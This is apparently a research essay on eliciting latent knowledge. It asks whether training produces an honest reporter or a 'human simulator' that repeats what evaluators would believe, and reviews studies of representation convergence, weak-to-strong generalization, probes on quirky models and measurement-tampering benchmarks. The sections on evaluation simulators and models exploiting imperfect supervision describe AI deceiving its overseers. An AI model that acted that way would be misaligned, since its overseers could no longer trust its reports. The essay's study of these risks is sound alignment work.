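Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent's concept must be translatable into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable quantities, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each has a hidden variable, *A* for Alice and *B* for Bob, that explains everything the observables have in common, meaning that the observables are independent given *A* and also independent given *B*. Alice can be sure that *B* determines *A*, whichever such variable Bob uses, exactly when *X*₁ alone determines *A* and *X*₂ alone does too. Temperature is an example, where the observables are the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in both parts, and once the temperature is known, the state of one part gives no further information about the other.

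To prove this, first suppose *A* can be read from either observable alone. Then the two observables share *A*, so *B* must contain it, because *B* contains everything they share. Conversely, Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as the hidden variable *B*. For *A* to follow from *B* in both cases, it must follow from each observable alone.

This is a real guarantee, but it doesn't fit the vault well. It assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the observables, but the vault's predictor may be much better than people at predicting what the cameras will show when a complicated plan is carried out. It also covers only concepts that people can infer from more than one part of what they observe, and successful tampering hides what happened to the diamond from all the cameras.

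The theorem has an approximate version, which allows each observable to leave a little uncertainty about the concept, but it does not solve the problem of tampering. Suppose the three-node net of theft, photograph and picture has two stretches of footage in place of the picture, each related to theft and photograph as the picture was. The uncertainty about theft is 0.469 bits before anyone looks, and averages 0.011 bits after one stretch of footage. "Theft" therefore nearly meets the condition, and the theorem guarantees that Bob's variable nearly determines it on average. But only one case in a thousand is a theft behind a photograph, so the guarantee would hold even if Bob's variable missed every one of them. These are the thefts that matter, and the vault's search for highly rated plans favours them.

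Concepts also may not keep converging as AI becomes more capable. Human concepts are useful to minds with limited computing power. A predictor with practically unlimited computing power might do best by tracking every molecule of air in the room, and then it wouldn't need human concepts. AI concepts might therefore become more like human ones up to some level of ability, and less like them beyond it. Growing similarity among today's models would not show whether this reversal happens before or after AI becomes dangerous.

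### What trained models have in common

Wentworth and Lorell think everyday evidence points to different minds converging on many of the same concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have the right concepts before they hear the words. Researchers find apparent representations of human concepts in neural networks, and engineers can sometimes merge parts of separately trained networks. The more systematic evidence goes back to Huh and colleagues' 2024 paper. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposed that models become more alike as they grow more capable, because they approach a shared statistical model of reality.

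Tests of this hypothesis compare representations, the lists of numbers that a network produces at each layer for each input. Two networks use unrelated coordinates, so researchers compare how each one arranges the same set of inputs. One common measure, mutual nearest neighbours, takes the *k* inputs that each network places closest to a given input and counts how many the two networks share. Another, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among all the inputs.

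In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison with a correction for chance. They gave 1,024 images to vision models from five families and the matching texts to language models from three, for a total of 204 pairs of models. They found that raw scores favour large models for two uninteresting reasons. First, even unrelated representations get a positive CKA score, which rises with the ratio of a network's width to the number of inputs. Second, researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. Width affects neighbour counts much less. With *k* = 10, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1 percent, at any width.

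To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the images and texts so that they no longer matched, and recomputed the final score each time. This gave a threshold *τ* that scores rarely exceed by chance. They then rescaled the real score *s* to (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or to zero if *s* was below *τ*. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

The correction made a large difference to the overall measures. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another overall measure, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. More capable models thus matched more closely in which inputs they represented as close to each other, but not in how close those inputs were. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared video models with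 language models.

Later work disputes how much of the overall similarity was an illusion. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used dozens of pretrained models and thousands of training runs to show that correcting the best score across layers can itself remove the trend in CKA. They therefore regard overall convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. Neither finding undermines the agreement about neighbours.

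Models may also have similar representations because they have similar designs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters using CKA, a measure of how similar their representations are. Untrained models, whose parameters were still random, scored 0.864 with each other, and trained ones only 0.612. The similarity that remained after training was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches an answer, and it was strongest on hard problems where the models reasoned badly. Chance can inflate CKA, so the exact figures deserve caution, but a high raw score need not come from anything the models have learned about the world.

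Researchers still disagree sharply about what the evidence as a whole shows. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but grants that nobody agrees on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) replies that similarity scores may mistake spurious correlations for shared representations, and connects this to the disjunction problem, an old puzzle in philosophy. In the vault example, suppose an internal state occurs both when a diamond is present and when a photograph of one covers the lens. The puzzle is whether the state means "diamond" or "diamond or photograph". Two networks with this state would look alike on ordinary footage, whichever it means. The essay recommends studying what a representation does when the system performs a task.

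#### Brains

ELK needs AI concepts to match human ones, but networks could all converge on the same alien concepts. Comparisons between vision and language models are some indirect evidence against this. Language models learn human concepts from human writing, while some of the vision models learn only by filling in missing parts of images. When such different models represent the same inputs as similar, they are probably picking up something in the world that people notice too.

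Recordings of brain activity allow a more direct comparison. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats images, text and brain activity as three projections of one underlying reality. If models approach a good representation of that reality, and brains share it, then whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like brains. It therefore examines whether a model's size, competence, training and use of several kinds of data predict how well it matches brain activity. This is a sensible test, but it has some of the same statistical problems. Gröger and colleagues cite work in which the choice of similarity measure changed which models best matched the brain, and other work in which fits with many dimensions inflated the match. A model could also match the brain's response to what a person sees without sharing the person's beliefs about what is hidden.

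#### Models that predict the results of actions

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied systems much closer to ARC's predictor. Each model takes past images and an action and predicts what comes next, and a planner uses the predictions to choose actions for tasks such as moving through a maze, pushing an object and handling a rope. The team built the models on four vision networks, which they kept fixed. DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE are transformers, like most language models, while ResNet has an older convolutional design. The predictor, the part of each model that makes the predictions, always had the same architecture. Over ten rounds of training, the researchers measured how closely each predictor's nearest neighbours matched those of a reference predictor built on DINOv2.

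Predictors built on SigLIP and MAE became clearly more like the reference in most tasks, but the one built on ResNet stayed near its low starting level. Li and colleagues also checked whether the predictors had inherited their similarity from the vision networks. In most cases the similarity fell at first, when an early predictor transformed the visual features, and often rose again with further training. The predictors generally did not move back towards their own vision networks as it rose, so learning to predict the same world had apparently made them more alike. The researchers also joined layers from two separately trained predictors with a small adapter, and reported only a limited loss of planning performance for several pairs of good models.

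Li and colleagues attribute the gap in the ResNet result to architecture, which would count against the view that all capable minds share the same concepts. But the ResNet model was also the worst planner in four of the five tasks. In the pushing task, it succeeded 26 percent of the time, against 90 percent for the reference. A defender of natural abstractions can reply that the model was not capable enough to converge on the same concepts.

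Even this study compares predictors on ordinary scenes, where the direct translator and the human simulator would give the same answers. A better test for ELK would use pairs of cases with identical footage but different hidden facts, such as a real diamond and a perfect photograph of one. Someone who sees only the footage couldn't tell the two cases apart, but a predictor with latent knowledge would, ideally in the same way as a person who knew the truth. On the evidence so far, a predictor with no recognisable concepts looks unlikely among today's models. There is much less evidence about the particular concepts that ELK needs, or about predictors far more capable than people.

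### Rewarding concepts that people recognise

An AI's concepts might drift away from human ones, and a developer could try to prevent this by rewarding the predictor for having concepts people recognise. The reader who proposed this imagined researchers doing "digital neuroscience" on the predictor as it trains. The more easily they found familiar things in it, the higher it would score, so a network with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would score higher than one whose neurons nobody could interpret. ARC rejected the proposal as uncompetitive because it changes how the predictor learns.

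ARC also had an objection that does not depend on efficiency. A network rewarded for interesting neurons can develop ones that look interesting but do nothing. To prevent this, the reward would have to depend on whether the recognisable parts contribute to the actual prediction, and ARC knew of no definition of "contribute" that would be adequate. It allowed that the proposal might work with good enough neuroscientists and definitions, but its success would then be mostly due to the advance in interpretability. If the plan relies on neuroscientists finding a solution that it doesn't specify, the breaker can assume that they fail to find one.

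ARC said the proposal would survive the worst case only if the builder could show that every alien model has a counterpart that people can understand, with the same behaviour and similar complexity. That is a demanding requirement, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another group that works on AI risk, pursued a similar idea in its visible thoughts project, which encouraged AI to think more like people. MIRI doubted that ELK had a worst-case solution and hoped to make the favourable cases more likely.

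Rewarding a predictor for using familiar concepts could make its forecasts less accurate, and how much less depends on how many good predictors there are. If capable learners converge on human concepts, the reward does little harm but is hardly necessary. If the only good predictor uses alien concepts, the reward may ruin its performance. The proposal is most useful between these extremes, where several predictors forecast equally well and some are easier to understand than others. Such ties are possible because, as Wentworth and Lorell point out, models with very different internal structures can make exactly the same predictions. In a tie, the reward could select the more readable model with little or no loss of accuracy. A developer could estimate the loss by training two predictors on the same data, one with the reward and one without, and comparing their forecasts, although the answer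 might change for a larger predictor.

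## Would training produce a human simulator?

A predictor that uses only human concepts could still end up with a dishonest reporter. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI and its developers the same set of variables, which rules out an ontology mismatch, but a version of the human simulator still appears in its mathematics. So a critic who doubts that AI will have alien concepts still has to explain why training would find the direct translator rather than the human simulator.

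### Equal scores on correct labels

Because the two reporters have the same training loss, Christiano and colleagues write that it is not obvious which one gradient descent would find, and that this is enough to worry them.

One reader of the contest post pointed out that the same labels can fit two meanings of a question. In one imagined world, people who ask "Is there a diamond in the room?" mean exactly that. In another, they mean "Do I believe there is a diamond in the room?" If people in both worlds label only cases where belief and fact agree, they produce identical training sets. ARC replied that it wanted different answers in the two worlds, and that this requires a term in the training objective that differs between them. It hoped to get that term from other things people say, because people can describe a case where belief and fact differ even if they could never set one up.

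Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem about the tie. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. In one example, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining. The developers have no record of the sunshine, so they cannot base the reward on it. Instead, an evaluator makes its own best guess, and the AI gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 if it doesn't. They call an AI that always gives the evaluator's best guess an "evaluation simulator", a broader term than "human simulator" because the evaluator might be a machine.

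An evaluator might make no mistakes during training but make some under other conditions. In that case, a training method that doesn't distinguish between agents that do as well as possible in training may produce the evaluation simulator. Similarly, an AI might learn to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn either to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. These differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

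Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. Their theorem makes ARC's claim precise, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce a human simulator. It also doesn't apply to methods that favour some reporters because of their internal structure.

The tie also includes more than two reporters. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post, treats the human simulator as one example of a reporter that learns to reason for itself instead of reading the predictor. If such a reporter learned from questions that people can answer, its reasoning may fail on harder ones, even if it doesn't model a person or aim to please anyone. This makes the breaker's job easier, because the counterexample can use any reporter that interprets footage about as well as a person does.

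### Mistakes in the labels

Label errors can break the tie between an honest reporter and a human simulator in the simulator's favour, but only if the errors follow a pattern. Suppose people judge 1,000 videos and get ten wrong. If the ten are random slips, nothing about a new video predicts whether people will misjudge it, so the truth remains the best guess at their label. A large network might memorise the ten slips, but that would not teach it how people think. If all ten misjudged videos show a photograph taped over the lens, a reporter that learns what fools people will score better than an honest one on every such video.

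*SIMIT* (2026), a study of vision-language models that improve themselves while in use, relies on a similar distinction. Label errors unrelated to the input leave the best solution unchanged even when they are fairly common, while errors concentrated on questions the model already gets wrong reinforce its mistakes. *SIMIT* measures this concentration as *δ* = Cov(*L*, *M*)/Var(*M*), where *L* is 1 for a wrong label and 0 otherwise, and *M* is 1 for a question the model first got wrong and 0 otherwise. This makes *δ* the labels' error rate on questions the model got wrong minus their error rate on the rest. Two sets of labels with the same number of errors can therefore have quite different effects.

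Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator makes learnable errors during training, every "robustly capable" agent is an evaluation simulator. This is a much stronger result than the one about the tie. A robustly capable agent chooses the highest-reward policy however the probabilities in its environment change. No real network is that good, so the theorem describes where perfect training would lead, and ordinary training may stop well short of that.

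The objective *L* + *λR* shows why Christiano and colleagues set errors aside. Let *m* be the amount by which the penalty *λR* is larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator. If people make learnable errors on a fraction *ε* of the questions, and each error adds *c* to the translator's loss, the objective still favors the translator as long as *εc* is less than *m*. A low enough error rate meets this condition if *m* is positive, but if *m* is zero or negative, the translator can at best tie with the simulator, however carefully people work. ARC therefore looked first for a penalty that would make *m* positive.

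It also had several ideas for reducing the errors:

- Penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better, so that arbitrary details of human answers no longer matter.
- Train an AI critic to point out how a person might be mistaken, and drop any question about which the person then becomes unsure.
- Make learning more efficient. A reporter that needs only 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000.
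- Look for the few examples with an unusually large influence on the reporter, and check or discard them.

The critic only helps with mistakes that people can recognise once someone points them out, but that may be enough, because developers choose the training questions and can leave out the hard ones. However, Christiano and colleagues cite an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky expects trouble with sufficiently powerful AI, since the best possible predictor of the labels will always take account of the person who produced them.

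### A ready-made model of people

A reporter may not have to learn much to simulate a person, because the vault's predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour to forecast what guards and thieves will do. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that the reporter would reuse this model, and almost inevitable if engineers train the reporter and predictor together. Christiano had this example in mind in an earlier essay on why models might predict human answers instead of answering honestly.

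ARC nevertheless left reuse out of its main counterexamples. A method that prevented reuse would not stop the reporter from building its own model of people, which could still be simpler than honest translation. A reporter that builds its own model is also a more general counterexample, because it applies even if the predictor has no model of people.

The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work too, such as its conclusion about where the diamond is. The human simulator has to find the predictor's model of people inside the building and adapt it to the person who provides the labels, who is watching a screen. Which is easier depends on how the predictor is built, so the possibility of reuse alone doesn't favour either reporter.

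The case for the simulator is stronger for language models, which learn by predicting what people write. Astral Codex Ten points out that a model may just be predicting text when it correctly denies that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, as it is when it wrongly says so, because a text that asks whether the superstition is true will probably go on to say that it isn't. So a true answer from a language model is weak evidence that the model is reporting what it knows.

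Recent experiments suggest that models can learn to imitate particular people, but sometimes need training to do it well. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) tested how well language models could reproduce individual annotators' labels and explanations. Prompts that described an annotator or gave examples of their work captured only part of the annotator's habits. Fine-tuning on the annotator's past work did much better. People's habits of judgement are therefore regular enough to learn, as the theorem about label errors requires.

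*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) asked models to play students with a specific misconception. Before training, the models kept abandoning the misconception for the correct answer, whether or not the feedback they received had addressed it. Training made them more faithful to the misconception, with substantial gains even on a dataset they had not trained on. Simulating a false belief was apparently harder for these models than solving the problem, which slightly favors the direct translator. But the training data in both studies rewarded imitation, so neither shows that a model would learn to imitate people from labels that are all correct.

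### A series of ever stronger evaluators

One reader of the contest post proposed training the reporter not to simulate its evaluators. Training would begin with an evaluator, H₁, who is easy to fool. If the reporter learned to simulate H₁, the trainers would punish it severely and move on to a slightly better evaluator, H₂, and so on up to H₁₀₀, who judges as well as a person can. A reporter that kept being caught might generalise and learn never to deceive anyone.

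The breaker answered that, after a few rounds, the reporter might instead extrapolate the series and "jump straight" to simulating H₁₀₀. This would earn a perfect score, because the trainers have no evaluator better than H₁₀₀ to catch it. The breaker was somewhat sceptical but granted that the method might produce honesty in practice.

The reader objected that a reporter trained only with weak evaluators could not have learned how H₁₀₀ thinks, and gave a numerical example. Each training case has a label *x* from H₁, which is wrong about 10 percent of the time, and a label *x*′ from H₁₀₀, which is always right. The reporter is given *x* but never *x*′. It receives a reward of 1 for agreeing with a correct *x*, 10 for contradicting a wrong *x*, and −1,000 in every other case.

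A reporter that copies H₁ averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −99.1. An honest reporter averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9, and so does a reporter that simulates H₁₀₀. The heavy penalties therefore rule out the weak simulators but leave the original tie between these two. Hiding *x*′ does not help much either. The diamond is either in the room or not, and the reporter gets the higher rewards exactly when it answers *x*′, so the reward reveals *x*′.

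The breaker also pointed out that models often learn information nobody showed them. The direct translator depends on this too, because to answer honestly a reporter must learn how the predictor's nodes match human ones, which nobody can show it.

Another participant, who wished this kind of approach worked, described a less exotic way for it to fail. The reporter first learns to imitate H₂. When H₃ catches it, it learns to skip ahead and imitate H₅, then H₁₀. An honest reporter would survive all hundred rounds, but so would one that imitates H₁₀₀, which is easier to learn in the breaker's case.

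The proposer then tried to make the target unpredictable. The trainers could sometimes grade wrongly on purpose, pick an evaluator at random each time, or draw a committee of 50 experts from a pool of 100. There are about 10²⁹ such committees, far too many to simulate separately. But if the labels are always correct, every committee gives the same answer and the random draw changes nothing. If committees make mistakes, the best strategy is to give the answer most of them would give, and a reporter can often estimate that by simulating the whole pool once. Random committees make it useless to copy one expert's private errors, but they don't remove errors that nearly all the experts share.

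The proposer conceded that none of these devices was certain to work, but hoped someone could prove that training was exponentially unlikely to produce a simulator of the full panel. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's contest post asked whether a counterexample would still count if such a theorem meant developers could train models "until the end of the universe" without seeing the counterexample occur. ARC's reasoning about the "banana" reporter implies that it should not count, since the theorem would be about what training produces in a given case. But such a theorem would be hard to prove for whatever predictor the breaker chooses.

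### Gradient descent and the barrel

The breaker justified assuming that the reporter learned to simulate H₁₀₀ by comparing training to drawing reporters at random from a giant barrel. The trainers throw back any that make a mistake in training and keep the first that makes none. If that one happens to be a human simulator, the method has failed.

A random draw from the programs with perfect scores favours the human simulator only if more of those programs are simulators than translators. Suppose a coin toss decides each bit of a program, so that a particular program of *K* bits has probability 2⁻ᴷ. If the simulator and the translator differ in length by 20 bits, the shorter one is about a million times more likely to be drawn. An argument that the draw favours the simulator therefore needs a further claim about which reporter is simpler.

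Gradient descent also differs from random search because it changes an existing network in small steps. A reporter might be short and accurate but unreachable by such steps. *Strongly disagree that this reward signal is necessary or sufficient to solve ELK*, a forum comment, bases an objection on this, arguing that rewards strengthen the circuits that produced the rewarded answers. An AI usually rewarded for honesty may therefore develop a circuit that leads from its world model to its answers, even if some rewards are mistaken. Nothing known about training rules this out, and appealing to the worst case does not show that only perfect rewards produce honest reporters.

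The objection holds for label errors. The claim that any learnable error favours the human simulator assumes that training finds the reporter with the lowest possible loss. Training may not turn a network that has become honest after millions of correct labels into a model of human psychology just to fit five wrong ones. The objection is weaker when the two reporters tie on correct labels. The same mechanism would also strengthen a circuit that leads from the network's model of people to its answers, since that circuit earns the same rewards on those labels. Which circuit came to dominate would depend on what the network contained at the start and how quickly each circuit improved.

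ARC acknowledged that gradient descent differs from random search, but replied that the builder must give a compelling argument that gradient descent will not find the simulator. In a separate discussion of reporters that might try to escape their training environment, ARC described gradient descent alone as "a fairly weak adversary" compared with a model that looks for ways out. It still regarded that as bad news in the worst case.

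Neither side has a theory that predicts which of two equally accurate reporters gradient descent will find. ARC can reasonably call this a gap in the builder's case, since a builder who wants a guarantee has to supply that theory. But without it, the breaker gives no reason to think that a human simulator is the probable result.

### Experiments where truth and labels differ

An experiment on this question needs a model that knows something, a labeller who gets it wrong, and researchers who can tell which of the two the reporter follows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., OpenAI, 2023) ran such an experiment. It trained a small language model on correct answers, used it to label new questions, and then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. The small model stood in for people and the large one for a superhuman AI. If the large model had only imitated its supervisor,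 it would have done no better than the small one.

The large models usually did better than their supervisors. When Burns and colleagues added a term to the objective that favoured the student's own confident answers over the labels, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, although its supervisor was only at GPT-2's level. Larger students also agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did. This is evidence against the idea that training on flawed labels must produce a simulator of the labeller. As Burns and colleagues warned, it is weaker evidence about human labellers, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, which may make human errors easier for them to copy than those of a small neural network.

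In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) came closer to reproducing the tie, in which two different reporters fit correct labels equally well. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They then trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's internal activations, to pick out correct answers in Alice's contexts, and tested them in Bob's. In Alice's contexts the model's answer matches the truth, so a probe that merely detected what the model was about to say would have scored as well in training as one that detected the truth.

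The probes mostly tracked the truth, especially when they read the middle layers. On a standard measure of how well a probe ranks true answers above false ones, the best method recovered 89 percent of the difference between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent on questions harder than those used to train the probe. ARC's simplest training method, which relies on honesty carrying over from easy questions to hard ones, worked fairly well here.

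A linear probe, however, is too limited a reporter to watch a video and reason about what a person would conclude. It could act as a human simulator only if the model had already computed the person's belief in an easily readable form. The larger reporters ARC has in mind could do this reasoning themselves. The researchers also designed Bob's errors to follow a regular pattern, and used questions they could answer themselves.

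Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues based *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) on ARC's story. In one of its four datasets, each example is a short program that tries to keep a diamond in a vault watched by three detectors. Some programs lose the diamond but tamper with the detectors. When all three detectors report a diamond, a reporter has to say whether the diamond is really there. The team's techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but did not reach the best possible performance. These results give little support to either side, since a reporter that fails may be bad at the task rather than simulating an observer.

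Later experiments have concentrated on models that withhold what they know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without ever stating it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. The researchers recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal computation. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the first leaves out. These experiments have less bearing on the human simulator, because they have no mistaken labeller for a reporter to imitate.

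There is also evidence that models follow their evaluators instead of the truth. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen note that models have exploited evaluation schemes built on imperfect supervision, with deceptive results. They propose rewarding honesty through peer prediction, a method from game theory for eliciting honest answers when nobody can check them reliably. If the argument from label errors is right, we should expect models to exploit flawed schemes. But a model can do this without a detailed picture of a person, for instance by learning that evaluators like long and confident answers.

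### What a success or a failure would prove

The breaker needs only one possible case in which training produces a human simulator, so an experiment that produces an honest reporter rules out only the case it tested. If 100 independent training runs all produced honest reporters, a developer could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate for runs of that kind was below about 3 percent. That would be valuable to know, but it would not refute the breaker, whose case involves a different predictor and harder questions.

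Some of the gap between the experiments and the counterexamples is unavoidable. In the contest discussion, ARC said that ELK only begins to apply to "pretty smart models", which can talk about hypothetical situations, because it is hard to say what a simpler model really knows. It still expected experiments on very small models to be interesting. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes another obstacle, which concerns AI agents that do research. Developers might train an agent on tasks that are easy to judge and trust it to do well on tasks that are hard to judge, but to check that this works they need a better way to judge the hard tasks. Experimenters get around this by using questions whose answers they know and a labeller who is weaker than they are. They still have to assume that the result carries over to questions that nobody can answer.

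A failure would be stronger evidence, because one example proves that something is possible. Suppose researchers trained a reporter only on correct labels, found that it repeated the labeller's mistakes on harder questions, and confirmed by other means that the predictor had the right answers. The builder could no longer dismiss the human simulator as hypothetical. The result would still apply to only one training method, and a better penalty might prevent the failure. But if the failure already occurred in a small model with recognisable concepts, the breaker would not need to assume an alien predictor, and the builder would have to explain why a larger and stranger one should be easier to interpret.

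## Penalties on complexity and the very large predictor

Correct labels cannot separate the direct translator from the human simulator, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) told contest entrants that a solution would probably need to penalize reporters based on their internal structure. The most familiar such penalty is on complexity.

### Why a simple reporter might be honest

A human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, including every concept, how those concepts depend on each other, and a procedure for reasoning from a video to a conclusion. The direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's internal state. It can leave out the relations between concepts because the predictor has already inferred what is happening. Christiano and colleagues therefore thought the translator might be simpler.

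Suppose the human Bayes net has 1,000 yes-or-no variables, each depending on three others. Each variable needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of the three others' values, so the simulator has to store 8,000 probabilities as well as a method of inference. The translator stores 1,000 definitions. If most of them just point to a node in the predictor, the translator is much smaller.

The builder can widen the gap by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for one fixed question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator then needs only one definition, while the simulator still needs the human model to answer well. Even one trustworthy answer could be useful, because engineers could then train a general reporter and require it to agree with the narrow one.

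Engineers have several ways to favour simple networks. Weight decay penalises large parameters, and early stopping ends training before the network has fitted every detail of the data. ARC's pseudocode uses the sum of the squared parameters, but ARC did not settle on one measure because it thought that a single counterexample would defeat essentially all of them.

### A translator that grows with the predictor

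The simulator's size depends only on the human model, while the translator's also depends on the predictor. The breaker may make the predictor as large as they like. In a large enough predictor, the definition of a single concept could take more space than the whole human model, and the penalty would then favour the simulator.

In ARC's example, the translator has to answer how many people are in a room using a predictor that models the world in terms of physics. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the translator has to specify which collections of bodies are people. If it represents molecules, the translator also has to specify which collections of molecules form a body. Representing atoms would add another layer to this specification, and representing fields would add one more.

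Christiano and colleagues concede that this example "isn't particularly realistic" and that it cannot scale indefinitely, because the physical world has only finite complexity. The counterexample can survive this limit, since the breaker needs only one predictor for which translation is longer than the human model. But that requirement is hard to meet for a narrow question, because the human model includes everything people know about vaults, thieves and cameras, and a few layers of physics may not make translation that long.

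Christiano and colleagues expect that other kinds of ontology mismatch could also make the translator long, and they point out that existing deep networks already look complicated inside. But experiments suggest the translator can be very short for some questions. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained linear probes that mostly tracked the truth with little more than one weight per activation. This result doesn't show that a simulator would have been longer, since a probe might read off a person's belief with just as few weights.

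*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a post that came out of a week's work with Christiano in 2021, gives the simulator a larger advantage than the ELK report does. It argues that a model has to learn how the world works to predict well, and how people see the world to understand their questions. Once it has learned both, a simulator needs only a few more bits to connect them through the observations. If so, a simplicity penalty could favour the simulator even without an enormous predictor. The ELK report counts the whole human model towards the simulator's complexity, which makes the penalty more likely to work and the breaker's job harder.

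### A worked example in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues made the argument more precise with John Conway's Game of Life. Its world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, with eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and a dead cell with exactly three comes to life. All other cells are dead at the next step. In the example, these cells are the fundamental reality, and the predictor has learned their rules.

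People in this world cannot see individual cells, only the number alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, which reduces a million bits to at most 20. From changes in these counts they have inferred a few kinds of object. One has size four and stays still, another has size five and moves diagonally, and a third has size 13 and moves straight along the grid. They call the confusing regions "active" or "stable", and have noticed that an active region emits the object that moves diagonally on about 2 percent of steps. They do not know that each kind of object is a precise pattern of live cells.

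Every question asks how likely it is that a given place contains a given object at a given time. ARC's published code has some slips, including a human inference function that starts from the predictor's prior beliefs instead of the human ones. The intended procedures are clear enough in words:

- The predictor gives a probability to every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with the counts so far, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.
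- The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells for the object in question, then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that have this pattern at the right place and time.
- The human simulator reduces each of the predictor's histories to the counts that people would see. It works out what a person would conclude from those counts, then averages these conclusions, giving more weight to more probable histories.

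The two reporters give different answers when the counts are misleading. The 2021 post describes a hypothetical "soup", its word for an unstable region, that regulates its own number of live cells and so looks like still life. People who had built thick walls of still life would believe their walls were intact while an adversary's soup crossed them. The translator would report soup, while the simulator would report a wall.

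To compare the reporters' sizes, ARC assumes that everything in them is simple except the translator's list of patterns and the simulator's rules about objects. The list grows in proportion to the number of cells in each pattern, and ARC assumes that the rules grow more slowly. If an object has 13,000 cells instead of 13, a person has to remember a longer number but does not need a thousand times as many rules. ARC concludes only that the translator may be the more complex reporter once the objects are large enough.

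ARC gives no figures, so these are invented for illustration. Describing a pattern in a box of *n* cells takes *n* bits, one for each cell. Describing the human rules takes 2,000 + 50 log₂ *n* bits, as if they included 50 sizes and speeds that need more digits when objects are larger.

| Cells in the pattern | Translator (bits) | Human rules (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2,332 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,498 |
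| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,664 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,997 |

The costs are equal near 2,570 cells. With smaller objects the penalty favours the translator, and with larger ones it favours the simulator.

#### Does a larger object need a longer description?

Most patterns in a box of *n* cells can't be described in many fewer than *n* bits. The box can hold 2ⁿ patterns, but there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one pattern in 1,000 can have a description that saves more than ten bits.

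Regular patterns are exceptions. A solid square of a million live cells can be described in about 20 bits, mostly by giving its two side lengths. If all human objects were like this, the translator would never catch up with the human rules, however large the objects were.

The number of live cells is not a reliable guide either. *Everything in Conway's Game of Life can be constructed from 15 gliders* (2022) reports that 15 gliders, which are five-cell patterns that move diagonally, can build any pattern that more gliders can build. Fifteen gliders have only 75 live cells, but the distances between them encode the design, so they may take millions of binary digits to write down.

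The objects that people have names for are also unlikely to be typical patterns. Most random arrangements of cells soon fall apart, and one that lasts has to meet strict conditions. Sometimes those conditions are a short description of the pattern. For example, programs have found large moving patterns in the Game of Life by searching for one with a given speed. The program and the speed together describe the pattern, however many cells it has, although the search may take a long time. A penalty on the length of the shortest program would depend only on that short description. Weight decay might penalize a much longer one, because it acts on a network's parameters, and gradient descent may never find a network that generates its definitions by searching.

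A translator may not need the whole pattern. It could check only 200 of an object's cells, since a random region would match all of them with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. The breaker can answer that a powerful search for plans would find fakes that match those 200 cells but differ elsewhere. But this reporter would be wrong only about fakes that pass its check, whereas the simulator is wrong about anything that produces the right counts.

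Under the worst-case standard, the breaker can still choose objects whose patterns are full of arbitrary detail and insist on an exact match. Growth would then be linear, as ARC says, but this depends on an assumption about the objects in the example that the rules of the Game of Life do not guarantee.

### Penalising a reporter that works with many predictors

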